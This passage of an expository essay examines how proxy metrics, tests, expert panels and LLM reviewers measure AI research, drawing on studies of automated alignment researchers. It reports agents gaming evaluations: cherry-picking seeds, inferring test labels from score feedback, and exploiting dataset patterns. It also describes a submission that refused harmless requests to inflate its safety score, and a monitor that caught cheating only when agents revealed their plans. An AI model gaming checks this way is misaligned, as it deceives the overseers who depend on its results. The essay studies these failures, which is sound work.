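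They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from those of the original. One method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true gain then followed the curve

R(d) = d × (α − βd),

where α describes the initial benefit and β the damage from over-optimisation. The peak comes at d = α/2β. To take invented values, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best result is a gain of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 samples. With 22,000 samples d is 3, and the gain has fallen to 0.75. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce high-scoring answers, gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more training data allowed a higher peak.

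These models were small by current standards, and the "truth" was itself a model. But in 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same deterioration in training methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

One proposed remedy is to use several reward models and trust only what they agree on. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) found that cautiously combining several models' scores nearly eliminated the decline under best-of-n sampling. But in *Helping or Herding?*, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) still found reward hacking with ensembles, because all the models in an ensemble made similar errors.

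Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score while staying close to the original model and being no more useful. The high scores that the search finds then come almost entirely from errors. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, further optimisation still improves quality.

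### An automated search for weak-to-strong methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, shows these problems in a full research loop. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

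The teacher was a model from the Qwen family with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. In the main task, they had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The measure of success was performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

Each term in the PGR formula is performance on test questions, and the ceiling is the student's score when trained on the correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5. Because the researchers have the correct labels, a program can compute this score, which gives a fuzzy-sounding problem a precise measure. A method for supervising a superhuman system in practice would have to work without those labels.

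Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own computing environment, and they shared findings through a forum and code through common storage. They sent their predictions to a remote server, which held the labels and returned a PGR. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, the best method had reached a PGR of 0.97.

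Some of the methods were simple in outline. One, which reached a PGR of 0.78, used the teacher's confidence and the strong model's predictions to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong. It then corrected the labels, trained the student on them, and used the student to correct them again.

The comparison with people is uneven, because the researchers tuned four existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit as often as they liked and saw the test score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which is used to guide the choice of method. Some of the 0.97 may therefore be specific to the test questions.

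### What the agents exploited

The agents found several ways to raise PGR without better supervision. Some relied on patterns in the data. In the mathematics task, where the student had to judge whether an answer was correct, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. In the coding task, agents grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and exploited the fact that some groups contained more errors. Agents also ran the code against their own tests to see which solutions worked, which is a sensible way to check code but doesn't show how a weak model can supervise a strong one.

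Other hacks targeted the evaluation. Agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. They also used changes in the returned score to work out the correct labels of individual test questions.

None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, although they had tried to remove exploitable patterns, for example by balancing correct and incorrect solutions at each difficulty level in the coding data. When they patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company detected and disqualified the offending entries.

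Limiting how often agents can see their score slows the leak of information from the evaluator, but it doesn't correct what the evaluator measures. Wen and colleagues found that a limit suppressed the hacks only when it was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks came back. This is likely because many shortcuts need little feedback. An agent that notices a pattern in the data can benefit from it with a single submission.

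Held-out data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that data. The mathematics and coding tasks already included test questions that were harder than the training questions or came from a different source. Methods that exploited patterns in the data still passed, because the harder questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the search on chat preferences, the task that had proved hardest to hack, and they recommend testing the results on entirely new datasets.

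### Whether the gains carried over

They did this with two of the methods that agents had found on the chat task, adjusting the settings for mathematics and coding but leaving the methods unchanged. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human baseline there. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code. An agent working only on chat preferences could not have detected this dependence from its score.

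The researchers ran a harder test in a production setting by adapting the label-correcting method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they extracted those preferences badly, since they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B. They also tried only one method, so the trial is weak evidence against automated research in general. It does show that a PGR of 0.78 on small models was a poor guide to the benefit in production, the setting that mattered.

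A production team would also care about things PGR omits, such as whether a method runs efficiently on the available hardware and fits the existing software. A search can raise its score without accounting for any of these.

### A loop with a separate audit

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), the study of ten alignment failures mentioned earlier, came from the same programme but put more checks between the agents' work and the conclusion. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models. The failures included deception, hallucination and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users when they are wrong. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

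The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and never saw the test questions. A separate evaluator ran three to five benchmarks for each failure and computed the share of the gap closed on each:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

It combined these shares by their geometric mean, which multiplies k numbers and takes the kth root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an arithmetic mean of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by exploiting one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

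The researchers then used a held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they tested the chosen methods separately with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios, converses with the model under test and scores its worst behaviour. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and length of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reported that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the original benchmarks.

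In an experiment with fewer benchmarks, a team could see only one for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads). Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed it by 2.0%. Without a variety of benchmarks, the team had found a method that fit one test but did almost nothing to help models resist hidden instructions in general.

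Capability checks guarded against another shortcut. A model that refuses every request will seldom help anyone do harm, so refusing more is an easy way to look safe. In a week-long run that targeted ten failures together on a larger model, the highest-scoring submission earned 48.02, but the evaluator rejected it for refusing harmless requests. The best submission that passed earned 21.61. Without the check, the search would have returned a less helpful model with a measured safety gain more than twice as large.

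These checks were coarse, however. In the main runs, a method failed only if its loss of capability was statistically clear, which took a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten passed. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

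They also compared the benchmark ranking with the audit for two of the failures. On deception, where a lower audit score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The difference between the last two was well within the error. On prompt injection the three scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Nearly all the improvement in audited behaviour had therefore come by the middle of the ranking. With so few methods audited, the improvement may have levelled off there or continued too slowly for the audit to detect. There was no clear worsening of the kind Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found.

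The monitor that reviewed the agents' work flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent reran the same model in the hope of getting a better score by luck. One such rerun reached the top three for its failure, but none of the flagged attempts became a reported method. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor could detect, which depended partly on agents revealing their plans in their written reasoning.

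The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. The 28 experts had up to eight hours per idea but could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents learned from every score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, which favours it for the reasons given earlier. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals 20%, but the human figure is an average. The agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. The evidence supports using agents as a source of candidates on problems with good benchmarks, but it does not show how the same experts would have done with a training budget and a leaderboard.

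In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 proposed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent optimised the Petri score directly, so the score was no longer an independent check, as it had been in the main experiments.

### Giving agents different directions

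Parallel agents waste effort if they all exploit the first idea that scores well. In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, while the agents in the other team chose their own.

Claude sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families, and the researchers measured their diversity by Shannon entropy,

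H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. The entropy is zero if all nine agents work on one family and about 3.2 bits if each works on a different one. The agents without assigned directions soon gathered around a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with directions stayed more diverse, improved faster and finished with a higher PGR. The other team still reached almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic.

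The directions worked best when they were loose. Results were much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. Agents that had committed to these ideas could not change course after an early bad result. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, though others dispute this.

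The August study gives less support to assigning directions. Chen and colleagues compared teams working on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that started from five different human ideas, one shared idea or none, with seven runs for each type of team. Five ideas gave more variety at the start, 1.9 bits against 1.5 for a shared idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. The teams without human ideas finished highest, although the differences were within the margin of error.

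Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The April team had vague directions, while the August teams had detailed proposals and each began with a shared review of the literature. The failures also had established remedies on which agents could reasonably converge. Different starting points can therefore delay convergence, but they do not always prevent it, and preventing it does not always improve the results. Diversity also does not protect against a bad metric, since nine agents with different approaches may all exploit the same gap in it.

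### What software tests leave out

Unit tests, the model of a good evaluator in programming, also measure less than people want. They can show that new code behaves correctly on certain inputs. A maintainer deciding whether to merge a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code base, also has to consider whether other people will be able to read, extend and repair the code.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests, four of which had passed the tests, and found none that a project could merge as it stood. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault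 in its main function that the developers' tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that repairing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each.

That comparison was small, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger one, in which four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that relies on automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

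Maintainers disagree and change their minds, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would count as reaching 50% of the human standard. After this correction, the models' success rate was still about 24 percentage points lower in maintainers' review than on the tests. Roughly half the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

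Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a change after review. The newest model compared was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. The tests still do not measure everything a maintainer checks, so the reason for a gap remains.

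Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that tests from pull requests are sometimes too strict, because their authors wrote them to check one particular change. A correct solution with a different function name could fail. Such a test is biased towards solutions that resemble the original, even when they are no better than the ones it rejects.

One response is to turn more of the maintainer's judgement into criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition in which maintainers define what they would accept. Some criteria remain mechanical, such as running an agent's new tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the fault. Other checks limit which files an agent may change, and a language model grades qualities such as readability. A solution that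 fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential scores zero.

One task asked for all warnings to be printed through a single function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The printed message was identical, so an ordinary behavioural test would have passed. The change failed the maintainer's criterion because a later edit to the function could send the first line somewhere else and split the message.

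The task authors looked for gaps in the criteria by writing bad solutions that might pass and valid ones that might fail. Lu and colleagues also asked an AI agent to look for ways to cheat. These checks can reveal some of the gaps that a search would exploit, but the task authors spent more than 40 hours on each task, far longer than it takes to write an ordinary unit test.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* adds more criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the instructions did not mention. At its release in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. The tasks were also larger, so the stricter criteria account for only part of the drop. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project had merged. Cognition's reviews had often found subtle faults in the merged code,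 including a security vulnerability that an agent discovered and human reviewers confirmed.

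## Expert opinion as the measure of a research proposal

A maintainer can write criteria for a code change because they know what the code should do. Nobody knows in advance what a research project will find, so laboratories and funders judge proposals by asking people who have done similar work. These opinions are usable as a score only if the experts broadly agree. One way to check is to have two groups judge the same work independently.

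### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has run this test twice. In 2014 its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Their paper *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Most of the agreement was about which papers to reject. Of the 43 papers that the first committee accepted, the second accepted only 22.

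By 2021 the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers and found no sign that it had. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, and each again rejected about half of what the other accepted. Two committees that independently accepted papers at random, at the actual acceptance rate of 22.7%, would disagree on 35% of them (2p(1 − p), where p is the acceptance rate). The experts' disagreement rate was therefore about a third lower than chance alone would produce.

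The committees agreed least about the best papers. NeurIPS selects a small share of accepted papers for talks and "spotlights". The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers, and only three were on both lists. The choice depends partly on how many people a paper would interest, so it is not purely a test of quality. But it resembles the task of an automated search, which has to find the best one or two of a hundred ideas rather than the best quarter.

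Some of the inconsistency is harmless, because papers near the acceptance line could reasonably go either way. The chairs had marked some decisions as borderline, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these as agreement, the disagreement fell to 16%. They also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of disputed papers and asked for their opinion. The chair called the paper borderline in 48% of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%.

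Even people who know a paper thoroughly disagree about its worth. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed on which was better about a third of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to separate the sources of variation in the 2014 scores. In their model, the score that reviewer j gives paper i is

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where fᵢ is the part of the judgement that all reviewers share, bⱼ is how generous or severe reviewer j is in general, and εᵢⱼ is reviewer j's own opinion of that paper. The three variances came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for severity, then, about half of the variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

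These figures imply a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, between two individual reviewers. If reviewers' opinions were independent, the averages of two groups of three should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. But the average scores of the two committees correlated at only 0.55. Reviewers on a committee discuss each paper, so they may come to share errors that averaging cannot remove.

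Agreement between reviewers also doesn't prove that they chose well. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. When they checked citations seven years later, they found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among the 414 accepted papers. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

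### Ratings of 135 proposals

Unlike a finished paper, a proposal has no results for reviewers to examine, whether they are people or language models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well people and models judge proposals for AI safety research. They recruited ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience, from two AI safety organisations.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 human-written proposals from the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated them, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering left three for each of 45 questions, or 135 in all. One proposed to test whether an AI system under monitoring can learn from side effects, such as delays, how to evade the monitor.

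Four researchers scored each proposal from 1, for a typical language-model idea, to 5, for one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. For each question they also rated their confidence in their scores as weak, medium or strong. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The two pairs on each question did not talk to each other, so Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

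### Discussion and confidence

The table shows how often the outside researchers preferred the same proposal when they compared two that answered the same question. Researchers choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Researchers working alone agreed barely more often than chance, and discussion by itself did not increase agreement. Discussion may lead two partners to agree more with each other but not with other researchers. Agreement was clearly above chance only among researchers who reported strong confidence after a discussion.

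Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion and confidence ratings are both worth including, but the evidence for confidence ratings is stronger. Among researchers with strong confidence, discussion raised agreement by nine points, from 59% to 68%. The standard error of that difference is about eight points, with 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Averaging the partners' scores from before they talked gave 57% agreement, which suggests that talking adds something that pooling scores does not, though this check used only 44 comparisons. One researcher also accounted for more than half of the strong-confidence comparisons after discussion, and that researcher's agreement with others had risen only from 59% to 62%.

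### From ratings to a benchmark

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. That researcher's preference became the gold label, the answer the benchmark treats as correct. All scores used the same scale, so a pair could combine proposals written for different questions, and most did. One proposal appeared in 40 of the first 166 pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs.

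The two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals that answered the same question, although only 19 such pairs remained. For the final 92 pairs, the team estimates that other researchers agree with the gold label 77% of the time.

This estimate is approximate because often no outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. In those cases, Baig and colleagues compared one outside researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The estimate also depends on which surplus pairs the team dropped to enforce the limit of ten. Other choices would have given between 70% and 82%.

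The 77% applies only to clear cases. Of about 540 possible comparisons between proposals for the same question (45 questions × 3 pairs × 4 researchers), only 19, less than 4%, passed the filter. People choosing between real proposals can't skip the other 96%, and on an ordinary pair they would agree about half the time. Baig and colleagues also tested their filters on the same ratings that produced the 77%, which probably makes the figure a little too high, for the same reason that a winning score is too high.

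Agreement and accuracy are different quantities. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

An agreement of 53% then implies that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and 77% implies about 87%. Experts who often disagree can therefore still judge better than chance. But if they share a bias, they will agree more often without being more accurate, and the formula will overestimate their accuracy.

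The filter also left two of the ten researchers with most of the gold labels. One supplied 38 of the 92 and another supplied 27, while four supplied none. A high score on TASTE would have shown mainly that a model could predict those two researchers' preferences.

### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. In 9% one researcher did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 5% it was unclear how far the proposals had to answer the question. Together these causes account for 37% of the disagreements, many of which could be prevented by clearer writing and more careful preparation.

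Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. An experiment could eventually settle these. To reduce them in the meantime, Baig and colleagues recommend that researchers judge only proposals in their own narrow areas.

In 21% of cases, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. For example, one researcher favoured a plan to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step that later work could build on. Their partner thought it unoriginal and preferred a different proposal. They understood each other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking. The remaining 19% of cases had other causes.

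### The price of a label

For each group of five questions, a researcher spent 90 minutes scoring alone and 60 minutes in discussion. The 45 questions made nine groups, with four researchers on each, so the total was

9 × 4 × 2.5 hours = 90 researcher-hours.

That is about an hour for each of the 92 pairs, or 40 minutes for each of the 135 proposals, not counting recruitment, instructions and analysis. Anthropic's agents produced 1,601 methods in their search for ways to reduce alignment failures. At 40 minutes each, experts would need about 1,070 hours to rate that many proposals. Expert panels can check an evaluator or choose among finalists, but they are too slow to score every step of a large search. This is one reason to train models on signals that take less expert time, such as citations.

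A less thorough procedure can produce meaningless labels. In a separate exercise without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers compared human-written proposals with proposals from the model, and each kind won about half the time. The researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, as they would if they had chosen at random. Random choices would produce an even split whatever the real difference in quality, so the result is not good evidence that the model's proposals were as good as the human ones. Baig and colleagues attribute it mostly to noise.

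They also ran a small blind test. In December 2025 they entered two AI-written proposals, picked from 40, in the fellowship's real selection round. None of the selectors noticed that a model had written them. One proposal came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. Each model read two proposals and the instructions the researchers had received, then predicted which proposal the researcher had scored higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%.

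With so few pairs, luck can explain most of these differences. A model that guesses on every pair will average 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points.

A model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average, which is what Fable 5 scored. The 19 actual scores average 52% with a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is also what guessing would produce. Models tend to make similar mistakes, so they are not 19 independent guessers, but the ranking is still very weak evidence of which model has better judgement. Distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses would take about 190 independent pairs, roughly twice as many as TASTE has.

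The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better supported. It is about 2.5 standard errors if the pairs are independent, but they are not fully independent because four of the proposals each appear in ten pairs. On the 52 pairs without those four proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a difference that could easily be chance.

There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

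The order of the two proposals also influenced the models' judgments, though it has nothing to do with quality. For the most sensitive model, reversing the order changed the probability assigned to each proposal by an average of 25 percentage points. The reported scores average over both orders, which cancels a simple preference for the first or second position. Even so, the models most sensitive to order tended to score worse.

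The models also paid too much attention to the question, though the instructions had told both them and the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications were based on how well they answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 same-question pairs. Fable 5 rose from 31% to 47%, still below the 69% it scored on pairs with different questions when the questions were shown.

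Models may also fail to use relevant knowledge they have. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at between 0.36 and 0.51. But the models' own preferences had little relation to novelty. They closely followed the models' views of importance, which poorly predicted what the researchers preferred.

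Showing the models examples of past ratings helped some and hurt others. This may be because the models' justifications often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such shortcuts might predict that researcher's next score, but they would not help a model recognise a good idea of an unfamiliar kind.

Models that were strong on other tasks did not always score well. The three highest scores came from models released in June and July 2026, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also released in July, scored only 51% and 48%. Baig and colleagues note that both were at the frontier on general agent tasks.

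### Ten minutes per proposal

One objection to TASTE is that the researchers and models judged the proposals too quickly. Each researcher spent about six minutes alone on each proposal and four more discussing it. The models used few tokens and could not search the web for earlier work. Another objection is that the comparison was unfair, because researchers could revise their scores after a discussion and models could not.

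The authors replied that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a script that tells it to imitate a discussion, and they pointed to Fable 5's improvement with more effort. They expected other ways of organising a model's work to raise its score. They also accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked, though they noted that each label took two people less than an hour.

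This reply covers the models' thinking time but not whether the researchers' labels would change with longer reading. Some probably would, since misreading and ignorance of earlier work together caused about a quarter of the disagreements. But NeurIPS reviewers had weeks to read, along with finished results and replies from the authors, and their committees still disagreed on half of the accepted papers. More time is unlikely to help when two researchers understand a proposal equally well but want different things from research.

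## Language models as reviewers of research

Expert labels can take an hour each, so systems that produce ideas or papers in bulk usually have a language model review them. Models did little better than guessing on the proposals in TASTE. They might do better on finished papers, which contain results to examine. Researchers can also compare a model's verdicts on papers with thousands of published conference decisions.

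### Scores, comparisons and ratings

In absolute scoring, a model reads one candidate with a set of instructions, such as a conference's reviewing guidelines, and returns a number. Each candidate needs only one reading, and the system can accept every candidate that scores above a fixed threshold. But some models give higher scores than others, so the same threshold can accept more candidates with one model than with another.

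Pairwise comparison avoids this problem by asking which of two candidates is better. A judge's general severity affects both candidates equally, so it cancels out. The order of the candidates can still affect the answer, as it did on TASTE, so a careful system asks twice, swapping the order the second time. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. With 100 candidates, there are 4,950 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 9,900 comparisons.

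A tournament compares only some of the pairs and uses the results to estimate a rating for every candidate. The usual method is the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. If candidates A and B have ratings Rᴀ and Rʙ, the expected result for A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rʙ − Rᴀ)/400)).

After the comparison, A's new rating is

Rᴀ + K × (S − E),

where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

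Suppose A has a rating of 1200, B has 1400 and K is 32. Then E is 0.24, so A should win about one time in four. If the judge prefers A, its rating rises by 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, to 1224, and B's falls to 1376. If the judge prefers B, A loses only about 8 points and B gains the same number, because that result was more likely.

Elo ratings only compare candidates with one another. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change any predicted result, and a tournament among a hundred worthless ideas will still produce a leader. A rating also measures success with a particular judge. If the judge favours confident writing, confidently written candidates will rise, and further rounds will make their lead more certain.

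### The reviewer in The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities, takes a machine-learning project from the first idea to a finished paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., *Nature*, 2026) describes the system and its automated reviewer. A model writes five reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as area chair, reading all five and deciding whether to accept the paper.

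Yamada and colleagues compared these decisions with those of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. For papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, they report a balanced accuracy of 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Their human benchmark, the two NeurIPS committees of 2021, also scored 66%.

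| | NeurIPS committee | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers it also accepts | 48% | 83% |
| Rejected papers it also rejects | 83% | 48% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

The averages match, but the human committee missed about half of the good papers, while the automated reviewer let through about half of the bad ones. Accepting bad papers is the worse error for a system that generates mostly weak work. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 generated papers deserve acceptance. At these rates, the automated reviewer would accept 83 of them along with 468 of the other 900, so 15% of the papers it accepted would be good. A human committee would accept 48 good papers and 153 others, so 24% of its selection would be good.

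The reviewer's agreement with the conference also depends on which model it uses. *GUIDE* (2025) ran an earlier version of the reviewer on ICLR 2025 papers. It matched 41% of the conference's decisions with DeepSeek-R1 and 61% with GPT-4.1-nano, but with GPT-4.1-nano it accepted few of the papers that the conference had accepted. With GPT-4o-mini it tended to reject everything.

Yamada and colleagues used their reviewer to show that The AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on newer models or gets more computing time. A lenient reviewer can detect such a trend if its leniency stays constant. But newer models may also write more persuasively, and a reviewer that responds to style would then give higher scores even if the science had not improved.

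Their check with human reviewers covered only three papers. They picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage and submitted the papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop with the organisers' consent. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and they withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so one acceptance in three is below its average. The team judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

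### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist proposes scientific hypotheses, mostly in biomedicine, where a laboratory test can take months. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents built on Google's Gemini models. Each new hypothesis enters a tournament with an Elo rating of 1200. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and, for the highest-rated ones, stages a debate before picking a winner. The debates made the ranking less sensitive to the order in which hypotheses were presented. Other agents use the patterns of wins and losses to write new hypotheses.

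Across 203 research goals, ratings rose steadily as the system spent more time on each goal. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system assigns these ratings itself, without independent ground truth. The agents learn from what wins, so ratings could rise because the hypotheses are getting better or because the agents are getting better at producing what the system rates highly.

To check the output independently, biomedical experts ranked the answers of four AI systems on 11 goals, with 1 as the best rank. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. But random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34, so the result does not show that the experts preferred Co-Scientist. Four language models that judged 15 goals all put Co-Scientist first.

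The laboratory results are more encouraging. Oncologists chose five drugs from 30 highly rated suggestions for treating a form of leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited cancer cells in a dish. In a separate test, the top-ranked hypothesis about how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species matched a discovery that another group had made but not yet published, so in this case the ranking clearly put a correct answer first. The drug tests are weaker evidence about the ranking because they covered only candidates that were highly rated and had passed an expert's screening. Testing some low-rated drugs as well would show whether the rating predicts success.

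### 166 papers in 17 days

In February 2026 the company Analemma started FARS, a system that writes machine-learning papers without human help, and let it run for 417 hours. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the system produced 166 papers at about $1,120 each. An evaluation agent accepted, returned or rejected each proposal before any experiment began. If a proposal failed repeatedly, the system went ahead with its best draft.

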